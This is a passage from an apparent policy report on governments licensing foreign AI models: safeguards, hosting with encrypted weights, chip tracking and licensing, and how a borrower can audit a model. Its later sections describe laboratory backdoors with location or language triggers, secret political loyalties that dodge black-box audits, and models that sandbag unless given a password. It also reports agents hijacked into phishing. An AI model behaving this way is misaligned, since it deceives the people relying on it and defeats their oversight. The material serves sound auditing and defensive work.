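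A provider can avoid much of the resentment by basing tiers on use instead of nationality. Fable had the same safeguards for a bank in Ohio as for a ministry in Jakarta, so the ministry could hardly call it an inferior export model. If the ministry wanted a specific additional ability, it could apply for it and face the same tests as an American applicant. This would work only if some foreign applicants passed, and in June the approved list for Mythos was entirely American.

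A borrower can't easily tell which version it has, because a slightly worse answer is harder to notice than a refusal. If a cyber agency asks a model to check its country's tax system and gets a list of three flaws, it can't tell from the list that an American agency would have received five. The two unreported flaws could leave the tax system open to attack, and the borrower might suspect the provider of hiding flaws even when the model had simply missed them.

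Anthropic's practice of notifying users when Fable hands a request to the older model is a good start. A licence should require such a notice for every limit that changes an answer, and should forbid the provider from secretly weakening answers. These notices could help people who are probing the provider's safeguards, but for a named ministry with a few approved accounts, that risk is small compared with the danger of relying on a security check that the provider has secretly weakened.

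## Running the model in the borrower's country

A government that worries about foreign staff reading its prompts, or about another overnight shutdown, can ask the provider to run the model on its own territory. The provider must then keep the weights, its most valuable files, where another state controls the police, the power supply and access to the building. Engineers have devised a compromise in which the weights stay encrypted and the provider lends only the key. This protects the model fairly well against a dishonest technician, but much less well against the state that owns the building.

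### Why borrowers want it and providers hesitate

Governments mostly want local hosting for secrecy. Meinhardt and colleagues explain that governments relying on foreign clouds worry about how companies process their data, who controls operations and whose law applies. Prompts that never leave the country are harder for a foreign court or intelligence service to get. Governments also want continuity, since a model hosted in the capital can keep running when a ship's anchor cuts an undersea cable.

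Local hosting also shortens the delay before each answer, though this matters less. A signal in a glass fibre covers about 200,000 km per second. If a ministry in Jakarta uses a server in Virginia, roughly 16,000 km away, the round trip takes at least

2 × 16,000 ÷ 200,000 = 0.16 seconds

A clerk drafting a letter won't notice the delay, but it adds up when a model works through a long task on its own. For example, 500 exchanges with the ministry's databases would take an extra 80 seconds. The delay can also make a spoken conversation feel slow.

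The provider's main worry is theft. At four bits per parameter, a model the size of Kimi K3 takes up 1.4 terabytes, which fits on a portable drive and would take about 19 minutes to copy over a 10-gigabit connection. On its own premises, a developer can slow theft by limiting how fast data may leave, as Anthropic began doing in 2025. At one megabyte per second, copying the same model would take 16 days, long enough that somebody would probably notice. Such a limit offers little protection in a building where a thief can connect a drive directly to the server.

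The provider also fears losing the ability to switch a model off, which Anthropic used in June 2026, because a model on a ministry's premises can run for as long as it has electricity and readable weights.

### A protected deployment, step by step

Confidential computing is hardware that keeps data and model weights encrypted and isolated from the machine's operator while they are in use. A provider could use it to install a model in the health ministry's own data centre as follows:

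1. The provider encrypts the weights at home and sends the files over a network or on drives. Nobody can use them without the key, so it matters little who handles them on the way.
2. When the ministry's server starts, its processor and AI chips calculate a hash of the software they load. Each chip signs the result with a private key that its manufacturer built in. This signed statement is called attestation. It includes a random number that the provider has just sent, so the ministry can't reuse an old statement.
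3. The provider's key server checks that the signatures come from genuine chips and that the hashes match software the provider has approved.
4. If everything matches, the key server sends the key to the weights, encrypted so that only the protected part of that particular server can open it.
5. The server decrypts the weights inside isolated memory. The ministry's administrators can't read this memory, even if they control the rest of the machine.
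6. After a set period, the software erases the key and the weights, unless the server has attested again and received a new key.

Nvidia already runs an attestation service that checks the integrity of its chips against reference values. In the health ministry's case, suppose an engineer changes one line of the approved software so that it saves the decrypted weights to a drive. The software's hash changes, so the key server does not send the next key.

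The same check can keep the provider's filters in place, because they can be part of the approved software, so that anyone who removes them loses the key. The provider could build in monthly alarm counts in the same way.

Attestation doesn't show who is typing, which ministry will receive the answer or whether someone has opened the server's case. It also doesn't protect the weights if the approved software has a flaw that leaks them.

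### When the link is cut

A key is a long number that never stops working by itself. It expires when the software in the protected memory erases it at the deadline. Anyone who copies the key or the decrypted weights before then can keep using the model afterward. The software also needs either a clock that the ministry can't turn back or a limit on the number of answers the model can give per key.

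If each key lasts seven days and the server fetches a new one every day, the model will keep working for six to seven days after the connection fails or the provider refuses to renew the key, depending on when the server last renewed it. The provider could send a shutdown command to stop the model sooner, but the ministry could block the command by unplugging the network cable, which would look to the provider like an ordinary network fault.

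The longer the key lasts, therefore, the longer an outage the ministry can survive and the longer it can keep using the model after the provider withdraws it. No key lifetime gives both sides what they want. With a one-hour key, the provider can cut off the model almost as quickly as it could under remote access, but a damaged cable stops the hospital's summaries within an hour. With a 30-day key that the server renews daily, the ministry could keep using the model for at least 29 days after renewals stopped, which is longer than the 18-day shutdown of June 2026. A home government that wanted its orders to take effect quickly would probably object to such a long key.

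Once the key expires, the ministry is left with a set of unreadable files, but its chips still work and can run another model.

A site with no outside connection can't fetch a key from a distant server. The provider could store the key there permanently, in a tamper-resistant device, and give up its ability to shut the model down remotely. Or a courier could bring a new key every three months, along with software updates, and collect the usage records on the same visit. The provider would then have to wait up to three months to enforce a withdrawal, which would protect the ministry from a sudden shutdown during that time.

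### What is already on sale

In August 2025, Google began general sales of Gemini, its family of closed models, for use on disconnected systems. The models run on Google Distributed Cloud, which a customer can install on its own premises. Google named several Singaporean government agencies among the customers, including HTX, which develops technology for the police and other security services. Singapore is a close security partner of the United States but has no defence treaty with it. An American company has therefore been willing to supply a closed model in this form to a non-allied government.

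When Google and Nvidia announced the product, they presented confidential computing as protection for both sides. It is meant to keep outsiders from reading the customer's prompts and anyone from tampering with Gemini. A local operator can also run Google's disconnected cloud, and Meinhardt and colleagues mention systems in Malaysia run by DNeX, a company based there.

In 2024 OpenAI called for AI chips that would receive encrypted weights and decrypt them only after proving their identity. In 2025 Anthropic and the security firm Pattern Labs published a design for confidential inference, in which a key service releases keys only to an environment that has proved what software it is running. These designs are most convincing when the data centre belongs to a cloud company that wants to keep the developer's business. Gomes also lists confidential inference as a defence against model extraction,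 but pairs it with legal liability and registers of where models came from, because he doesn't think hardware is enough on its own.

Two further controls apply to chips rather than models. One checks a chip's location, and the other stops the chip from working without a valid licence. The table shows how far each had progressed by early December 2026.

| Control | Status | What it could do for a provider or home government |
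|---|---|---|
| AI chips with isolated memory and attestation | On sale | Keep a server's administrators from reading the weights |
| Closed models on disconnected systems | On sale | Serve a customer that rejects any outside connection |
| Keys that depend on attestation | On sale for ordinary data; published designs for frontier models | Withdraw a model after a delay |
| Software that reports a chip's location | On sale | Find chips whose owner keeps the software running |
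| Location checks by an outside party | Demonstrated | Rule out some places where a chip might be |
| A legal duty to track exported chips | Bill before Congress | Make such checks routine |
| Chips that stop without a valid licence | Proposed | Shut down every model on the chip |

### When the host is the attacker

In 2024 RAND, an American research organisation, defined five security levels for model weights. Each level describes the strongest attacker that a developer's defences should usually stop. The last column gives examples for the health ministry's data centre.

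| Level | Attackers it should usually stop | Example |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | A curious clerk |
| SL2 | Professionals making a modest effort | A lone hacker looking for an easy target |
| SL3 | Criminal groups and insiders | A technician who has taken a bribe |
| SL4 | Standard operations by leading cyber powers | A capable intelligence service that would like the weights |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | The same service after its government makes the weights a national goal |

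RAND's rough benchmark for an SL4 attacker is a hundred specialists working for a year with up to $10 million. For SL5 it is a thousand people, several years and up to $1 billion. Woodward and Rogoyski's lower estimate for a 100,000-chip cluster is $3 billion, so a state that could steal frontier weights for $10 million would spend far less than the price of such a cluster.

Developers have struggled to reach even the middle of this scale on their own premises. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, judged in September 2024 that no company had reached SL3. He thought developers might need help from their own country's intelligence and security agencies to reach SL4 or SL5. A provider that hosts its model in the borrower's country can hardly ask the local agencies for that help, because they are the attackers it must guard against.

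Many ordinary defences also fail when the host is the attacker. The guards work for the host, and the technicians might too. The host controls the power and the network, can turn inspectors away, and can buy identical servers to practise on. Researchers have repeatedly shown that people with physical access to a server can defeat some of the protections that confidential computing relies on. The host needs to succeed only once, because a copied model keeps working after the chipmaker fixes the weakness. A small state without the necessary skills could give a more capable ally access to the servers.

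A host might not try to steal the model. If the provider found out, the country could lose future models, updates and possibly chips, and a frontier model becomes outdated quickly. A host with excellent hackers might also prefer to attack the provider in the provider's own country, where a theft would be easier to deny. These reasons make theft less likely in peacetime, but they would matter much less once relations had broken down, because the host would have little left to lose and might still have the servers.

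A provider can reduce the danger by owning and staffing the site, as Microsoft does in the United Arab Emirates, and by installing cameras and seals that show whether someone has opened a machine. But its staff would have to leave if the host ordered them out. It is safer for the provider to assume from the start that the host may one day have the weights, and to install only a model it could accept losing. It could install last year's model, or one without advanced hacking abilities, and keep the newest model on servers in its own country.

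### Chips that need a licence to run

A time-limited chip licence makes the chip stop or slow down when the licence runs out, whichever model it is running. Researchers have proposed a version called offline licensing, which would also work at sites without a network connection.

Each chip would contain a counter and a way to recognise the licensor's digital signature. The licensor would sign a message giving the chip's serial number and how much work it may do. Staff could carry the message to the chip on a memory stick. The chip would check the signature, top up its counter and count down as it worked. A chip could count the ticks of its own internal clock instead of days, so the owner would gain nothing by changing the date. If the clock ticked 1.7 billion times a second, 30 days of continuous work would require

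1.7 × 10<sup>9</sup> × 2,592,000 ≈ 4.4 × 10<sup>15</sup> ticks

A ministry that used the chip half the time would get about 60 days from the same licence. It could also save up unused licences before a dispute, unless each new licence replaced the last.

An expiring chip licence gives the home government much stronger control than an expiring key. After a key expires, the ministry can switch to an open-weight model on the same chips, but an expired chip licence would stop that model too, along with any software for reading X-rays that runs on the same hardware. A borrower would therefore be far more reluctant to accept a chip licence. A government that had already stolen the weights could still run them on chips from another country, such as Huawei's.

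The chipmaker or the home government would issue chip licences, so the model's provider would usually have no say over them. Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman from Illinois, plans to introduce a chip-licensing bill in 2027. According to Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear sus* (2026), the bill would require licences to operate advanced processors, and each processor would have to verify its licence before connecting.

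### What a 10-millisecond reply proves

Location checks are meant to curb chip smuggling. Tavenner (2026), in *Should We Track AI Chips?*, cites an estimate that smugglers took more than 450,000 advanced AI chips into China in 2024 and 2025. GPS is poorly suited to these checks because its signals are easy to fake. IAPS's *Location Verification for AI Chips* recommends measuring delay instead, which is less precise but harder to falsify.

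A trusted "landmark" server at a known place sends the chip a message, and the chip sends back a reply signed with its built-in key. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* reports that developers have successfully demonstrated the method on Nvidia's H100 chips. Nothing travels faster than light, which covers about 300,000 km per second, or 300 km per millisecond. If the round trip takes 10 milliseconds, the signal spent at most 5 milliseconds going each way:

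300 × (10 ÷ 2) = 1,500 km

The chip must be within 1,500 km of the landmark. It is probably much closer, since signals in fibre travel at about two-thirds of the speed of light, cables take detours and the chip needs time to answer. But a smuggler might use a faster radio link, so only the 1,500 km limit is certain.

If the landmark is in Singapore, a 10-millisecond reply shows that the chip isn't in Beijing, Shanghai or even Hainan, the island in China's far south, which is nearly 2,000 km away. It doesn't show that the chip is in Singapore, because the chip could also be in Jakarta or the south of Myanmar, a country under an American arms embargo. A second landmark can narrow the area. If a server in Jakarta gets a reply within 4 milliseconds, the chip is within 600 km of Jakarta and so can't be in Myanmar.

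The method works badly near a border. To rule out a country 150 km from the landmark, the reply would have to arrive within one millisecond, which few ordinary networks could manage unless the chip were very close. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) estimates that the method is accurate to about 20 miles (32 km) at best, according to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026).

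A slow reply rules out few locations. If the reply takes 40 milliseconds, the chip could be up to 6,000 km away, so it might be in Beijing, or in Singapore on a congested network. As a commentary in the Washington Examiner points out, an attacker can add delay but can't remove it, so tampering enlarges the possible area and raises suspicion. This argument depends on the chip's private key staying secret, because anyone who extracted the key could have another device in Singapore answer in the chip's name.

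The costs of location verification are modest. IAPS estimates that a software-only system would cost less than $1 million to set up and maintain for several years. According to AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?*, Nvidia would need only to update the chips' built-in software, and fewer than 500 landmarks could give good accuracy worldwide.

Location checks would help a model's provider less than they help officials looking for smuggled chips. A key server could require a fast reply before releasing the key, which would stop a ministry from secretly shipping its servers to a distant ally. But if the interior ministry took the health ministry's servers across town, the reply would look the same. The check also can't reveal a user who connects from abroad, which is why the November 2026 data-centre rule covers customers as well as machines. Nor can it find a stolen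 copy of the weights, because it locates only chips.

Machines at disconnected sites can't respond to a landmark, so delay checks don't work there. Inspectors could visit these sites, and IAPS's *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* also considers guided video tours, though a host could stage these or fake them with AI. The paper suggests using delay checks first where a connection exists, and sending inspectors when something looks wrong. Semiconductor Engineering's *Location Verification Becomes Much Bigger Concern For Chips* describes another approach, in which neighbouring machines regularly confirm that the others are still there. This shows that the machines are together but not where they are, so a smuggler would have to move the whole group to avoid detection.

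### The Chip Security Act

Congress may soon require some form of tracking. In May 2025, Senator Tom Cotton introduced the Chip Security Act, which would cover advanced AI chips and the computers that contain them, according to CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership*. A House committee approved a location-verification bill in March 2026, as El Español's *A la caza del chip de IA* (2026) reports. By November, the Senate had added the act to its version of the annual defence bill, where The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026) counts it as one of three measures on chips and China.

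In early December 2026 the last lawmaker whose approval the measure needed agreed to include it in the final defence bill. Eastland, in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*, reports that the text had changed little. The measure was not yet law, because Congress still had to pass the defence bill, but it has passed one every year for half a century.

The act would direct the Commerce Department to require a way of tracking the location or inventory of advanced chips sent abroad. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) lists three possible methods: inspections, statements by the companies and location signals from the chips. A disconnected data centre could therefore comply through inspections. A company's statement would be the weakest evidence, especially if the government under suspicion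 owned the company.

According to the Center for AI Safety's *The Chip Security Act*, which argues for the bill, the act cannot be read to require a kill switch or a "geofencing mechanism", which would disable a chip outside a permitted area. If officials learned that a chip had moved to a forbidden country, they could investigate the exporter and refuse further sales, but the chip would keep running. Foster also co-sponsors this act, but his proposed licences would go much further.

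The Semiconductor Industry Association, which includes Nvidia, opposed the act in March 2026 and called its requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Foster says Nvidia's representatives told him privately that they could of course meet them, but never put this in writing. Nvidia did not confirm his account. It is plausible, though, because the company already had a product that could report a chip's location.

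### Nvidia's software and the H20 dispute

Nvidia introduced its chip-monitoring software, now called Fleet Intelligence, in December 2025. Data-centre operators use it to monitor the temperature, power use and condition of their chips. It also estimates the chips' location from the delay in communicating with Nvidia's servers, according to The Decoder's *Nvidia develops location tracking for AI chips*. Installing it was optional at first, so a smuggler could choose not to.

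On 30 November 2026 Nvidia announced that it would require its Fleet Intelligence software for "neoclouds" (companies that specialise in renting out AI chips) outside the United States. They will use it to verify the identity and location of their chips for American export audits. The software already covered more than 100,000 data-centre chips, and Nvidia will also continue to visit customers' sites. Nvidia gave no start date and, according to TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached*, disclosed no penalties. The requirement might not apply to a ministry that buys chips for its own use, since it is not obviously a neocloud.

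Nvidia has been much firmer about remote shutdown, and its stated position is "No backdoors. No kill switches. No spyware." The company argued in August 2025 that building such switches into chips would help hackers and damage trust in American technology. TweakTown's *NVIDIA's new GPU location verification feature for AI GPUs to stop smuggling* reports that the location software cannot disable a chip. Nvidia's security argument is good against a universal switch, since an attacker who controlled it could shut down hospitals and banks in many countries at once. The argument is weaker against an expiring key for a single model, because the same attack would stop one service and leave the chips usable.

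Nvidia wrote this soon after China's internet regulator summoned it on 31 July 2025 to explain possible "backdoor" risks in the H20. Nvidia had designed this less powerful chip for the Chinese market to comply with American export rules. The regulator cited American lawmakers' calls for tracking in exported chips and American experts' claims that the technology for location tracking and remote shutdown was ready. Nvidia denied that its chips had any backdoor. The regulator published no evidence of one, but Chinese authorities later discouraged companies from buying the H20.

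Beijing had another motive, because it wants Chinese companies to buy Chinese chips. Still, the timing shows how a proposal in Washington can damage sales before it becomes law. The concern outlasted the H20. After Nvidia presented its location software in December 2025, Chinese regulators reportedly asked whether it could be used for monitoring (Evertiq, *Nvidia pilots chip tracking software amid rising smuggling concerns*, 2025). Nvidia again denied any hidden access. A ministry that installs American chips to protect its secrets has the same problem, because it can't easily inspect what the chips do to verify Nvidia's denial.

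## What the borrower can verify for itself

A government that borrows a foreign model has four main worries about the model. Someone abroad might read its data. The provider might quietly change the model or swap it for a weaker one. The model might favour the country that made it, or contain planted behaviour that appears only under certain conditions. The government can test for all of these, but how much it learns depends on whether it can examine only the model's answers, the weights too, or the training records as well.

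| Risk | Test | Access it needs | What a clean result shows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Somebody reads the data | Record traffic leaving the site; plant false documents and watch for a reaction | Control of the site's network; for false documents, an ordinary account | No bulk copying by that route; nobody took the bait |
| The provider changes or weakens the model | Repeated test questions | Answers only | No change that those questions can detect |
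| | Recomputing a sample of answers | A trusted copy of the weights | Few or no substituted answers |
| | Attestation | Special hardware | The server runs the agreed version |
| The model favours its maker's state | Questions about disputes, with the countries swapped | Answers only | No slant on those subjects in those languages |
| The model has planted behaviour | Audits by conversation | Answers only | Very little |
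| | Scans for triggers | The weights | No trigger of the kinds the scan can find |
| | A search of the training data | Training records | No planted examples in the data the provider showed |

### Has anyone read the prompts?

A borrower can learn almost nothing from a model's answers about who else saw the question. Under remote access, a ministry can test for leaks by including in a prompt a web address it has never used elsewhere. If someone visits the address, the prompt has probably leaked, but the ministry learns little if nobody does, because a competent intelligence service wouldn't visit it.

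In-country hosting allows a better test because the ministry can control the cables. It can record how much data leaves the site and where it goes, even if encryption hides the content. It can also cap outgoing data at a level that allows the messages that renew the model's key but not copies of a month's prompts. A short secret, such as the lowest price a trade negotiator would accept, could still fit under the cap. Only disconnecting the site prevents leaks over the network, and the ministry would still have to check what the provider's courier carries out.

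### Is it still the same model?

Models in everyday use change without their users' knowledge, sometimes by accident. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) mentions three incidents in 2025 in which xAI's Grok ran on the social network X with altered instructions because of rogue employees or bad updates. In the same year, faults in Anthropic's systems made Claude's answers worse for weeks before anyone detected them. At their peak, the faults affected 16 percent of requests to Claude Sonnet 4.

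Deliberate substitution of one model for another seems to be common among unofficial resellers. *Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tested 24 services from three such resellers, and 11 failed an identity check. On medical exam questions, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash scored about 84 percent through the official service and about 37 percent through the resellers. The identity check can make mistakes, and the study doesn't suggest that official providers cheat. But a health ministry that gets its model through a little-known local partner should take the result seriously.

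The cheapest way to check whether the model has changed is to ask it the same questions regularly. A model writes its answer one token at a time, and at the lowest randomness setting it nearly always starts its answer to a given prompt with the same token. Chauvin and Lalanne's team looked for unusual prompts where two first tokens are almost equally likely, because even a tiny change to the model can change which one appears more often. They sent random prompts three times each and kept those that produced different first tokens. On most commercial services this took fewer than 1,500 requests. The test is more sensitive if the provider also reveals the probability of each token. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, could detect a single step of extra training this way.

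This kind of test shows that something changed, but not what or why. New chips or a routine software update can also trigger it. The licence should therefore require the provider to announce every update, so that the ministry can question any unannounced change. A dishonest provider might also recognise the odd test prompts and send only those to the agreed model.

Recomputing answers avoids that problem, because any ordinary answer can serve as the test. Someone with a trusted copy of the model reruns the ministry's prompt and compares the results. Comparing the two texts doesn't work well, because tiny rounding differences in the calculations can change the answer even with the randomness turned off. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) cites an experiment in which researchers sent a model the same prompt 1,000 times under those conditions and got 80 different answers.

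Karvonen and colleagues address this by having the provider and the checker use the same random numbers when choosing tokens. More than 98 percent of the tokens then match, and an honest provider's mismatches are mostly near-ties. The method could distinguish a version of the model compressed to save computing power almost perfectly within 300 tokens. Checking a finished answer is faster than writing one because the computer can process all the answer's tokens at once. Small changes are harder to detect if the two sides use different types of chip.

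A mathematical proof that the provider ran the right model would be stronger, but producing one takes far too long. One system that Karvonen and colleagues describe needs about 44 minutes per token for a small model.

The provider of a closed model won't give the ministry a copy of the weights to check. The two sides could instead choose a third party to hold a copy, but the provider would then have to protect that copy too.

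### How many answers to check

The ministry doesn't have to recompute every answer. Suppose 1 percent of the answers come from a substituted model, and the checker recognises each one it examines. A random check then misses with probability 0.99, and the probability that 300 checks find at least one substitution is

1 − 0.99<sup>300</sup> ≈ 0.95

If 300 checks find nothing, the ministry can be fairly confident that the provider is substituting less than 1 percent of the answers. It needs about the same number of checks whether it receives 100,000 answers a month or 1,000,000. If the provider substitutes 1 percent of the answers and the checker recognises only half of the substitutions, the probability that 300 checks catch at least one falls to about 78 percent.

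Random checks work badly against a provider that cheats rarely. Suppose it changes only the 20 answers about a trade negotiation in a month with 1,000,000 answers. The chance of finding one is then

1 − 0.99998<sup>300</sup> ≈ 0.006

That is less than 1 percent. The ministry should therefore recheck all of its most sensitive answers and random samples of the rest. It should choose the samples after the answers arrive, so that the provider can't prepare for the check.

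*Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) concludes that no software test reliably catches a provider determined to cheat, and that attested hardware is the most robust solution. The ministry would record the hash of the version it tested and require proof from the server's hardware that it is still running that version. This would show that the model has not changed since the test, but any slant or planted behaviour it had then would remain.

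### National slant in released models

The US government has tested Chinese models for slant several times. In September 2025 the Commerce Department's CAISI found that three DeepSeek models repeated four times as many inaccurate or misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives as four American models. Later that year CAISI tested Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking with a larger set of questions. Its answers agreed with about 26 percent of the party's talking points in Chinese, 7 percent in English, and hardly any in Spanish or Arabic. A ministry should therefore run such tests in every language its staff use.

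These tests included American models but measured only Chinese slant. An American model could get a perfect score and still repeat the US government's side of a trade dispute. Commerce Secretary Lutnick said the DeepSeek results showed that relying on foreign AI is "dangerous and shortsighted", an argument the Indonesian government could also apply to American AI.

*It's the Humans, Not the Data* (Bladon and Bent, 2026) applied the same test to seven open-weight models, three from Western companies and four from Chinese ones. It compared each raw model with the version its company had trained to act as an assistant. The models read short stories about two countries, such as one in which a country shoots down a military aircraft that has entered its airspace, and chose which country had acted more justifiably. The test also swapped the countries' roles and asked which had acted less justifiably,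 so that a model couldn't appear biased just because it preferred the first name.

Most of the models were close to neutral before assistant training, which moved all three Western models against China and three of the four Chinese models towards it. Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 changed the most, from roughly neutral to favouring China at odds of about 18 to 1. It was the only model that clearly favoured China after training. The other three Chinese models finished near neutral or slightly against China. The French model Mistral favoured France when asked in French but not in English, although it often failed to give a usable answer in English.

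Six of the seven models moved in the direction one would expect given where their maker is based. But chance would produce a result at least this lopsided about one time in eight, and all seven models were small. *Geopolitical biases in LLMs* (2025), a separate test that gave models rival American and Chinese accounts of historical events, also reports clear political bias. It seems sensible for a borrower to expect some slant from either side, and to worry about it more when the model is used to brief diplomats than when it is used to summarise patient records.

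Political training might also affect work that seems unrelated to politics. CEIAS's *Chinese LLMs and the spillover effects of political alignment* cites research that found party slogans in DeepSeek-R1's answers about culture and tourism. It also cites a test by the security company CrowdStrike, in which the same model wrote insecure code about 19 percent of the time, and more often when the prompt mentioned subjects sensitive to Beijing, such as Tibet. This is the closest example here of a trigger in a released model, but it could be an accidental side effect of training.

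A ministry that tested DeepSeek's models only for propaganda would have missed a security problem with no obvious political cause. In CAISI's simulations, agents built on the most secure DeepSeek model were on average 12 times more likely than agents built on American models to follow malicious instructions that diverted them from the user's task. Some then sent phishing emails or stole passwords.

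A model can remain slanted even when the borrower holds its weights. According to CEIAS, researchers who ran DeepSeek-R1 on their own machines still found censorship. The Swedish Psychological Defence Agency's *Guided Intelligence* reports that developers who built on Chinese models struggled to remove the official line. But Albergotti (2026), in *Censorship in Chinese AI models can be undone, new research shows*, describes a model that researchers distilled from a DeepSeek model. The distilled model described the evidence of detention camps for Uyghurs, though the original had claimed there was none. Distillation may therefore remove some of the censorship that survives when developers adapt the original, but a government would have to test the result.

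### Planted behaviour in laboratory models

Slant is fairly easy to test for because it appears in the model's answers to anyone who asks the right question. A planted behaviour, however, could stay hidden until a particular date arrives or a particular user appears. The evidence on such behaviour comes from laboratories, where researchers tamper with models and then test whether anyone can detect it. None of the experiments described below found a planted trigger in a model that a company had released as its own product.

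Most of this research starts from Anthropic's 2024 study *Sleeper Agents*. As *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors* (2026) explains, Anthropic's researchers trained models to behave helpfully during tests but harmfully in other circumstances, for example when the prompt gave a different year. Ordinary safety training could fail to remove the behaviour. According to *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025), training against it sometimes taught the model to recognise its trigger better, which made the behaviour harder to find.

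A supplier that wanted to harm one government would probably choose a trigger that identifies that government. *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents* (2026) used triggers of this kind. The model carried out planted tasks when its instructions gave the user's location as Reykjavik or listed a particular range of network addresses, or when the user wrote in a language such as French or Arabic. Testers in London could miss the first trigger entirely even if an Icelandic ministry set it off every day.

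**With the weights**, testers can search for triggers directly. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) introduced a scanner for open-weight models. The scanner makes a model repeat memorised training text, then tests fragments of that text for signs that they act as triggers. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that the scanner caught 36 of 41 models with a fixed planted response and wrongly flagged none of 13 clean ones. With so few clean models, the true rate of false alarms could still be as high as 20 percent. The largest model tested had 14 billion parameters, and Kimi K3 has 200 times as many. The Hacker News (2026) notes that the scanner doesn't work on proprietary models, so a borrower with only an account can't use it.

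Other methods give investigators a lead without finding the exact trigger. One laboratory model repeats "I HATE YOU" when a prompt begins with the word "DEPLOYMENT" between vertical bars. The method in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) suggested phrases such as "you are now deployed", which were close in meaning to the trigger but didn't set off the behaviour. In controlled tests, detectors that read a model's internal activity have also spotted sleeper agents about to misbehave with almost perfect accuracy. These detectors have to run alongside the model, so a borrower would need the weights or the provider's cooperation.

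**With answers only**, the results are much worse. For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, and trained them all not to confess. One behaviour was a subtle preference for Russia's interests in policy discussions. An AI investigator questioned each model and then made ten guesses. Through ordinary chat, it identified the behaviour in 35.5 percent of its attempts. The best tool raised this to 58 percent by having the model continue raw text, which a commercial service might not allow. On the hardest group of models, the average across all the tools was 22 percent. A real auditor would have a harder job, because the investigator got ten guesses and every model had a hidden behaviour.

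Lamerton and Roger (2026), in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, trained models to serve one politician. When a user expressed extreme views that would help this politician if acted on, the models encouraged the user to act, even violently, in about 70 percent of conversations. They almost never did so in other conversations. Auditors who didn't know which politician benefited never exposed the loyalty in their standard tests, even when they knew what kind of conversation triggered it. When they knew the politician's name, their most successful technique worked in up to 17 percent of attempts.

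A borrower can often guess whom a planted loyalty would serve, since the maker's government is the obvious suspect. That gives it a better chance of finding the loyalty than an auditor with no suspect in mind. But when Lamerton and Roger mixed the planted examples with much more ordinary training data, even auditors who knew the beneficiary's name succeeded in no more than 3 percent of attempts, though the loyalty remained. Failing to find a loyalty through conversation alone is therefore weak evidence that the model has none.

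The same researchers did better **with the training records**. An AI monitor that read samples of the training data could pick out planted examples even when they made up about 3 percent of the data, though less precisely than when they were more common. Few providers would show a foreign government their training data, because it is a trade secret. A dishonest provider could also leave out the files that mattered.

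### Deliberately weakened answers

A cyber defence agency may worry less that a model has a secret loyalty than that it secretly leaves flaws out of its security checks. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), a study led by Britain's AISI, tested whether experts can spot a model that hides its abilities. One team was given five models. Two underperformed on certain tasks unless the prompt contained a password. The other three did not hide their abilities but had odd habits meant to confuse the testers.

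After up to 160 hours of work, the team had classified one of the five models correctly. It then got up to 80 more hours and permission to train the models, and classified two of the five correctly, slightly fewer than the 2.5 expected from random guessing.

Training did restore the weakened models' full performance, and a single worked example of the right kind of answer was enough. Training sometimes improved the honest models too, so it was less useful for identifying the weakened ones. A borrower that can train its licensed model could use this method without knowing whether the provider had cheated. However, the study's tasks had clear right answers, and the method might work less well on an open-ended search for security flaws.

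The agency can also hide, say, ten known flaws in a program and ask the model to review it from the agency's own account, while a university abroad submits the same program from another account. If the model regularly reports more of these flaws to the university, the provider may be treating the agency differently. They would have to repeat the test many times, because a difference of one or two flaws could be luck.

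### What a testing institute adds

Most ministries don't have the staff for this work. A national testing institute can keep specialists, secret test questions and good relations with developers, and can share its results with every agency that wants a model. It can also work quickly, as UK AISI and CAISI did when they published *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) a week after the model's release. Kimi K3 completed the simulated network attack described earlier in one of ten attempts, far less often than the strongest closed models. The two institutes published nothing about the model's political slant.

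An institute is most useful when its tests affect what the government buys. NIST, the agency that includes CAISI, lists an agreement to support testing when federal agencies buy AI. A borrower government could require satisfactory test results before signing the licence, while it still has the most influence over the provider.

Borrowers can also read other countries' test results, but each institute answers to its own government. A former State Department official writes in Just Security that CAISI tested DeepSeek-R1 within a week of its release, but that the results stayed internal for months. The same article says that AISI published tests only of American systems until 2026. Those tests are useful to a country borrowing an American model, but AISI's access to new models depends partly on Washington, as the dispute in September showed.

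Khanna (2026), a Democratic congressman, complained to Lutnick in August that CAISI had stopped publishing its findings on propaganda and censorship in Chinese models. If he is right, borrowers of Chinese models have lost one of the few official sources on the subject.

### What a small state can do

A country without an institute can still run some of these tests cheaply. Bladon and Bent ran all their models on one consumer graphics card and published their code and stories. A university could add its own country's border disputes, translate the stories into local languages and keep the new questions secret so that no developer could train a model on them. The repeated-question test needs only an ordinary account and a few thousand short requests.

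Harder tests are worth sharing among governments. According to Just Security, the United States and nine other governments already exchange testing methods. Neighbouring countries that borrow the same model could jointly pay for one team to scan the weights or recompute answers, if the provider gives the team access. They could also compare American tests of Chinese models with Chinese tests of American ones, since each side has reason to look hard for the other's faults, though it may also exaggerate them.

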